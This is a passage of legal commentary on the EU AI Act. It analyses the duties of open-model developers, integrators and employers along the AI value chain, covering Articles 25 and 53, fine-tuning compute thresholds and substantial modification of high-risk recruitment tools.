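Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to firms that build on it. Article 53(2) lifts that duty, and the duty to keep technical documentation for the authorities, for open models without systemic risk. So the Act exempts D from preparing documentation for I, but elsewhere requires D to agree in writing on what information I needs.

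Kazeeva considers the relief in Article 53(2) nearly worthless, because developers would have to publish most of the same information anyway. This is largely true of the model's architecture, capabilities and limitations, which D must publish to qualify, but less so of the training data. Annex XII, which lists what integrators should receive, includes information on the data used for training, testing and validation. D can leave that out and publish only a summary of the training content, which need not cover quality checks or bias tests. The relief therefore lets D withhold the information that I most needs for Article 10.

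The two provisions can still be applied together. D would not have to prepare a file for every possible user under Article 53(2), but would have to help under Article 25(4) when the provider of a high-risk system needs specific information. The wording supports this reading, since Article 53(2) lists the duties it removes and Article 25(4) is not among them. The legislators also expressly left general-purpose models out of the open-source exception in Article 25(4), which would make little sense if open models were exempt anyway.

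Article 54(6) exempts open-source developers outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. If D is based outside the EU, authorities that want to enforce Article 25(4) may therefore have no one in the EU to contact. Kazeeva sees the exemption as a privilege for foreign companies and attributes it to lobbying by large technology firms. The privilege is smaller than she suggests, because developers established in the EU never needed a representative.

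### How a download could produce a written agreement

Firm I downloaded the weights from a public page without D's knowledge. The only text between them is the licence, which typically grants permissions and disclaims warranties. Negotiating separately with every firm that downloads a popular model would be impossible for most open-source projects. D could perhaps add a standard annex to the licence describing the information and help it offers, so that anyone who accepted the licence also accepted the annex. Whether that would count as a written agreement under Article 25(4) is untested.

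Schnurr proposes that the duty should arise only where the supplier has a direct contract with the high-risk system's provider about that system. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct showed that they knew of such a use and accepted it. D would owe nothing to I for an anonymous download, but would have to cooperate if it took payment from I to help adapt the model for ranking applicants. Schnurr fears that without such a limit, rules meant for high-risk systems would spread through the whole market for digital services, and some suppliers might withdraw.

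This is a proposal for how to apply the Act, and Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) contains no opt-out like the one in Article 25(2). The Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, published his paper in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are his own. The proposal is workable. He worries most about web services that an AI system calls while running, because their operators may not know that their service is part of a high-risk product, and it is hard to disagree with him on that point.

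Limiting Article 25(4) to parties who already have an agreement fits open models less well. The provision tells the parties to make an agreement, so this limit would let a supplier avoid the duty by avoiding contracts. Most people who download an open model have no other dealings with its developer, so the legislators' decision to keep open general-purpose models within Article 25(4) would have almost no effect.

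The literal reading also creates a problem for I. If both parties must make an agreement and D does not reply, using the model at all may put I in breach, and it would have to choose a model whose developer will sign. That could create a market for paid compliance support, which D could offer without losing its open-source relief as long as the support was optional. The Commission planned to issue guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but does not appear to have published them yet.

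### How far open weights solve the problem

Defenders of open-source developers can reply that a company running an open model on its own servers needs the developer's help less than a customer of a closed model would. It can run as many tests as it likes, examine the model's internal workings, retrain it, and keep using the same version for years. It also controls the logs, whereas a firm that uses a model over the internet typically can't see the supplier's logs. Teichmann accepts that a company with an open model may be better able to inspect it, and may then share responsibility for modifications.

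Schnurr partly supports this reply. He writes that the finished system's performance can in principle be tested independently, though information from suppliers makes testing easier and helps explain failures. I's own tests are probably better evidence about age bias in the rankings than anything D could provide.

The reply is weaker on security and weakest on data. Schnurr warns that some vulnerabilities might go undetected even when the provider tests the finished system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose 2024 article Kazeeva cites, generally favours open models but also says that people who have only the weights and code have a limited ability to understand, verify or mitigate a model's vulnerabilities. Testing also cannot produce the records of dataset composition that Article 10 requires. A good model card would help, but D decides how much to put in it.

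Most of the information I lacks is the same for every firm that builds on D's model. D could describe its training data and bias tests once, on the page where it publishes the weights, with much the same effort however many firms download them. Schnurr recommends this kind of public disclosure for general, non-sensitive information. But the Act does not require it of D, and Recital 89 encourages only developers of components other than general-purpose models to publish model cards and data sheets.

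## When the organisation that uses the system becomes its provider

An employer that buys a ranking tool and follows the instructions is a deployer. It can become a provider, with all the duties in Article 16, even if nobody outside its own HR department ever uses the system. The result depends on what E does:

| What E does | E's role | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Buys I's tool and uses it as instructed | Deployer | Article 3(4) |
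| Builds its own ranking tool on D's model | Provider | Article 3(3), through "own use" in Article 3(11) |
| Turns a general assistant to ranking applicants | Usually provider | Article 25(1)(c) |
| Substantially modifies I's tool | Provider | Article 25(1)(b) |

Whenever E becomes a provider and uses the system itself, it has a deployer's duties as well.

### Renaming a tool or building one

A buyer can become a provider just by renaming the tool. Under Article 25(1)(a), anyone who puts their name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in service becomes its provider, according to the *Article 25* page of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. If E rolls out I's tool to its subsidiaries as "E TalentRank", E is the provider. It is less clear whether putting E's logo on the page where applicants upload their CVs has the same effect, because the logo may only identify the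 employer. Contracts can allocate the obligations differently, so E could ask firm I to agree in writing to keep the provider's obligations. If E had downloaded the tool under an open licence, it would probably have no such contract.

If E instead builds its own ranking tool on D's model, it is a provider even without Article 25. It has developed a system and put it into service, because "putting into service" includes supply "for own use". The same is true if E hires a contractor to build the tool, because the definition of provider includes anyone who "has an AI system" developed. The definition also requires the system to be put into service under the provider's own name or trademark, which an internal tool may not carry. But reading that requirement strictly would exclude most in-house systems and leave the words "for own use" with little effect.

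### Fine-tuning D's model

E might fine-tune D's model before building its tool, training it further on E's own examples, such as old CVs and the recruiters' decisions on them. E could then be the provider of a general-purpose model as well as of a system. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act does not specify what kind of modification creates a new model, and the European Commission tried to fill the gap in its July 2025 guidelines. Under those guidelines, a modifier becomes a model provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The Commission says the guidelines will inform its enforcement.

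A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.) Suppose D's model has 8 billion parameters and D trained it on 15 trillion tokens, while E fine-tunes it on 100 million:

- D's training took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.
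- The threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³.
- E's fine-tuning takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

E is at one fifty-thousandth of the threshold for becoming a model provider. At roughly a thousand tokens per CV, it has used 100,000 CVs and would need about five billion to reach the threshold.

Even above the threshold, E's duties as a model provider would cover only its modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. For instance, E would add details of its new data sources to D's documentation. Recital 97 also exempts some models that a company uses only internally, but not if the use affects people's rights, so E could hardly rely on it for a recruitment tool.

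None of this affects whether E is the provider of a high-risk system. A hundred million tokens of past hiring decisions may be enough to make the model favour younger applicants. E can also become a system's provider without training anything.

### Turning a general assistant to ranking applicants

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general chat assistant and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the assistant a job description, CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes a provider under Article 25(1)(c) because it has changed the assistant's intended purpose to one that Annex III lists as high-risk, even though it has not altered the assistant technically.

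Since this company wrote software around the assistant, it could also be a provider as the developer of a new system. Its duties would be the same either way, but the assistant's vendor would have to help it under Article 25(2) only if Article 25(1) applied. An employer that just pastes CVs into the chat window, with a standing instruction to rank them, has arguably not developed a system, in which case only Article 25(1)(c) could make it a provider.

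That provision applies only if someone modifies the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". It may therefore not apply to many assistants, because the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat a broadly marketed assistant as already high-risk unless the vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. E would then be using a high-risk system for one of its intended purposes, so it would be only a deployer, and the vendor would have the provider's duties. The draft's general principles do not state this consequence for E, but it seems to follow.

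DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) starts from the opposite position, that the user of a general assistant defines its intended purpose and so may become its provider. DLA Piper then acknowledges that the Commission's draft complicates this. The starting position is also hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), under which the provider specifies the intended purpose.

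Under the Commission's draft, a line in the vendor's terms of service excluding recruitment is not enough to shift the provider's role to E if the vendor's examples or marketing promote that use. DLA Piper observes that many vendors advertise their assistants for HR and recruitment. E therefore has to read the marketing as well as the terms to judge whether it would become the provider. The more clearly the vendor has excluded recruitment, the more likely E is to become the provider if it ranks applicants anyway.

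### When recruiters use an assistant informally

Schnurr also considers a company that gives a general assistant to all its employees. The HR department still screens and ranks candidates by hand, but recruiters may use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some may use it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. He finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. He has the same doubt about university teachers who use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the answers themselves. He warns that, because people use general assistants for so many purposes, a low threshold for becoming a provider could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's proportionate approach.

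The exemption in Article 6(3) for minor tasks may resolve some of these cases. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), turning unstructured data into structured data counts as a narrow procedural task under the Commission's draft, but ranking or scoring material, or labelling it as more or less useful, does not. Summarising every CV under the same headings is therefore probably exempt, while comparing candidates' suitability for the job probably isn't, especially since the exemption never covers profiling, which includes automated evaluation of someone's performance at work. Free-form summaries are harder to classify because what the assistant leaves out can affect who gets an interview.

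Under the Commission's draft, having a recruiter make the final decision does not change the system's purpose, though human involvement can help to show that a task is merely preparatory. Dividing the work among several tools does not help E either, because the draft treats tools that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system.

Employers can also base an argument on the word "modify" in Article 25(1)(c). The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for certain uses outside the intended purpose, and that term would be largely redundant if every such use modified the purpose. On this reading, one recruiter's improvised prompt would be misuse, whereas an HR department's instruction to rank all applicants with the assistant would give it a new purpose. This is an inference from the definitions, and its weakness is that an employer could remain a deployer by never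 putting the practice in writing, though the effect on applicants would be the same. Looking at what staff regularly do, as well as at written policy, would fix that.

Schnurr asks for guidance on this kind of gradual drift, and on AI agents that plan and use tools by themselves. An agent with a broad assignment might start assessing job candidates even though nobody decided to use it for recruitment. He considers Article 25(1)(c) badly suited to that situation, and it is unclear who would have modified the agent's intended purpose.

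### Substantially modifying a high-risk tool

If E changes a tool that is already high-risk, Article 25(1)(b) is the relevant provision. *Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

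Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department reconfigures the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the vendor did not anticipate these changes in its assessment, they are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

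He then describes four smaller changes, which he considers more ambiguous:

- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.
- It periodically retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using the vendor's own settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

Changing the settings is probably safest for the retailer, because a vendor that supplies them can be expected to have assessed the range they allow. Retraining is riskier, since it can change how the tool treats different demographic groups, and much depends on whether the vendor planned for it. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications under Article 43(4). Replacing the language model may require a new conformity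 assessment, but the vendor made that change, so it doesn't make the retailer a provider.

The Act's wording creates a problem when the retailer uses the tool for all vacancies. A substantial modification is a change *to the system*, but the retailer has changed only which jobs it uses the system for. Article 25(1)(c) does not apply either, because it covers only systems not yet classified as high-risk. On a literal reading, the retailer remains a deployer, though it may be breaching its duty to follow the instructions for use.

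Schnurr points out that vendors can choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment, because the broader it is, the fewer later changes count as substantial. Firm I could do more testing at the start and sell a tool that employers can adapt freely, or it could test narrowly and leave employers with the risk of becoming providers.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Schnurr cites the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect. He recommends that the AI Office publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical-device software already does. He also suggests considering a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though he acknowledges this would create more work.

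According to the Commission's draft on classification, its promised guidelines on the value chain will give more detail on all three routes by which someone else becomes the provider. Schnurr lists guidance on substantial modification among the AI Office's projects. Neither appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### What the first provider still owes

When E becomes a provider under Article 25(1), the first provider stops being the provider under Article 25(2), but only of "that specific AI system". If E substantially modifies I's tool, firm I is no longer the provider of E's version, but it remains the provider of the tool it sells to everyone else.

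Firm I must still give E the information, technical access and other help that E needs to comply. E will mostly need this help for the new conformity assessment, because firm I has the original test results. But Schnurr finds no direct duty on E to tell firm I about the modification, and a vendor with many customers may be unable to monitor them all, so in practice E will have to ask for help.

The first provider does not have to help the new provider if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". Such a notice suits a general assistant. It probably wouldn't work for I's ranking tool, which is high-risk from the start, so E cannot change it into a high-risk system.

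The exception is also badly drafted, because it begins "This paragraph shall not apply" and the same paragraph contains the rule that releases the first provider. Under a literal reading, a vendor that forbade high-risk uses would remain a provider alongside E, while a vendor that forbade nothing would be released. This is very unlikely to be the intention, since the rest of the sentence mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation. The legislators restructured the paragraph in 2026 but kept the opening words, as the comparison of the two versions on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows.

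If the vendor's notice clearly excludes recruitment and E still uses the assistant to rank applicants, E becomes the provider and has no right to the vendor's help under Article 25(2). Without that help, E would struggle to complete a conformity assessment for a closed assistant, and would do better to buy a tool meant for recruitment. With an open assistant from D, E could at least examine the weights and run its own tests.

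Schnurr notes that the Act does not settle what form a notice must take, where it must appear, or whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards. D could put one in the model card and the documentation, but could not enforce safeguards on copies that people have already downloaded.

### A possible gap for hobby projects

All three routes in Article 25(1) apply only if someone has already placed the system on the market or put it into service. Suppose a student writes a CV-ranking tool for fun and uploads it under an open licence, and E downloads it and uses it unchanged, under its original name. Like other hobbyists, the student has not placed the tool on the market, and may not have put it into service either, since an upload may not count as direct supply.

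Article 25(1) then does not apply to E, and E does not clearly meet the definition of a provider. E arguably puts the tool into service for its own use, but a provider must also have developed the system or had it developed, and E has only downloaded it. On a literal reading, E is the deployer of a high-risk system that has no provider, so nobody had to assess the tool before E used it on applicants. E may also have no instructions to follow. The result is the same if the student wrote the tool for archivists and E uses it on CVs, because Article 25(1)(c) has the same precondition. This analysis is an inference from the definitions, not an established interpretation.

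A court could close the gap by treating the upload as direct supply to E. The student would then be the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that few hobbyists could meet. The court could instead treat E's preparations as development. A ranking tool needs a job profile and usually a connection to the employer's applicant records, and E has arguably finished the system by supplying them. This is fairer, because E chose to use the tool for hiring and can test it on real applications. But it stretches the meaning of "develops", and if courts applied it consistently, ordinary customers of I's tool could become providers when they set it up.

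The gap probably affects few cases. A company's free release will often count as commercial, and few employers are likely to use a student's ranking tool unchanged. If E rewrites part of the code or adds its own scoring method, it can't easily argue that it has developed nothing.
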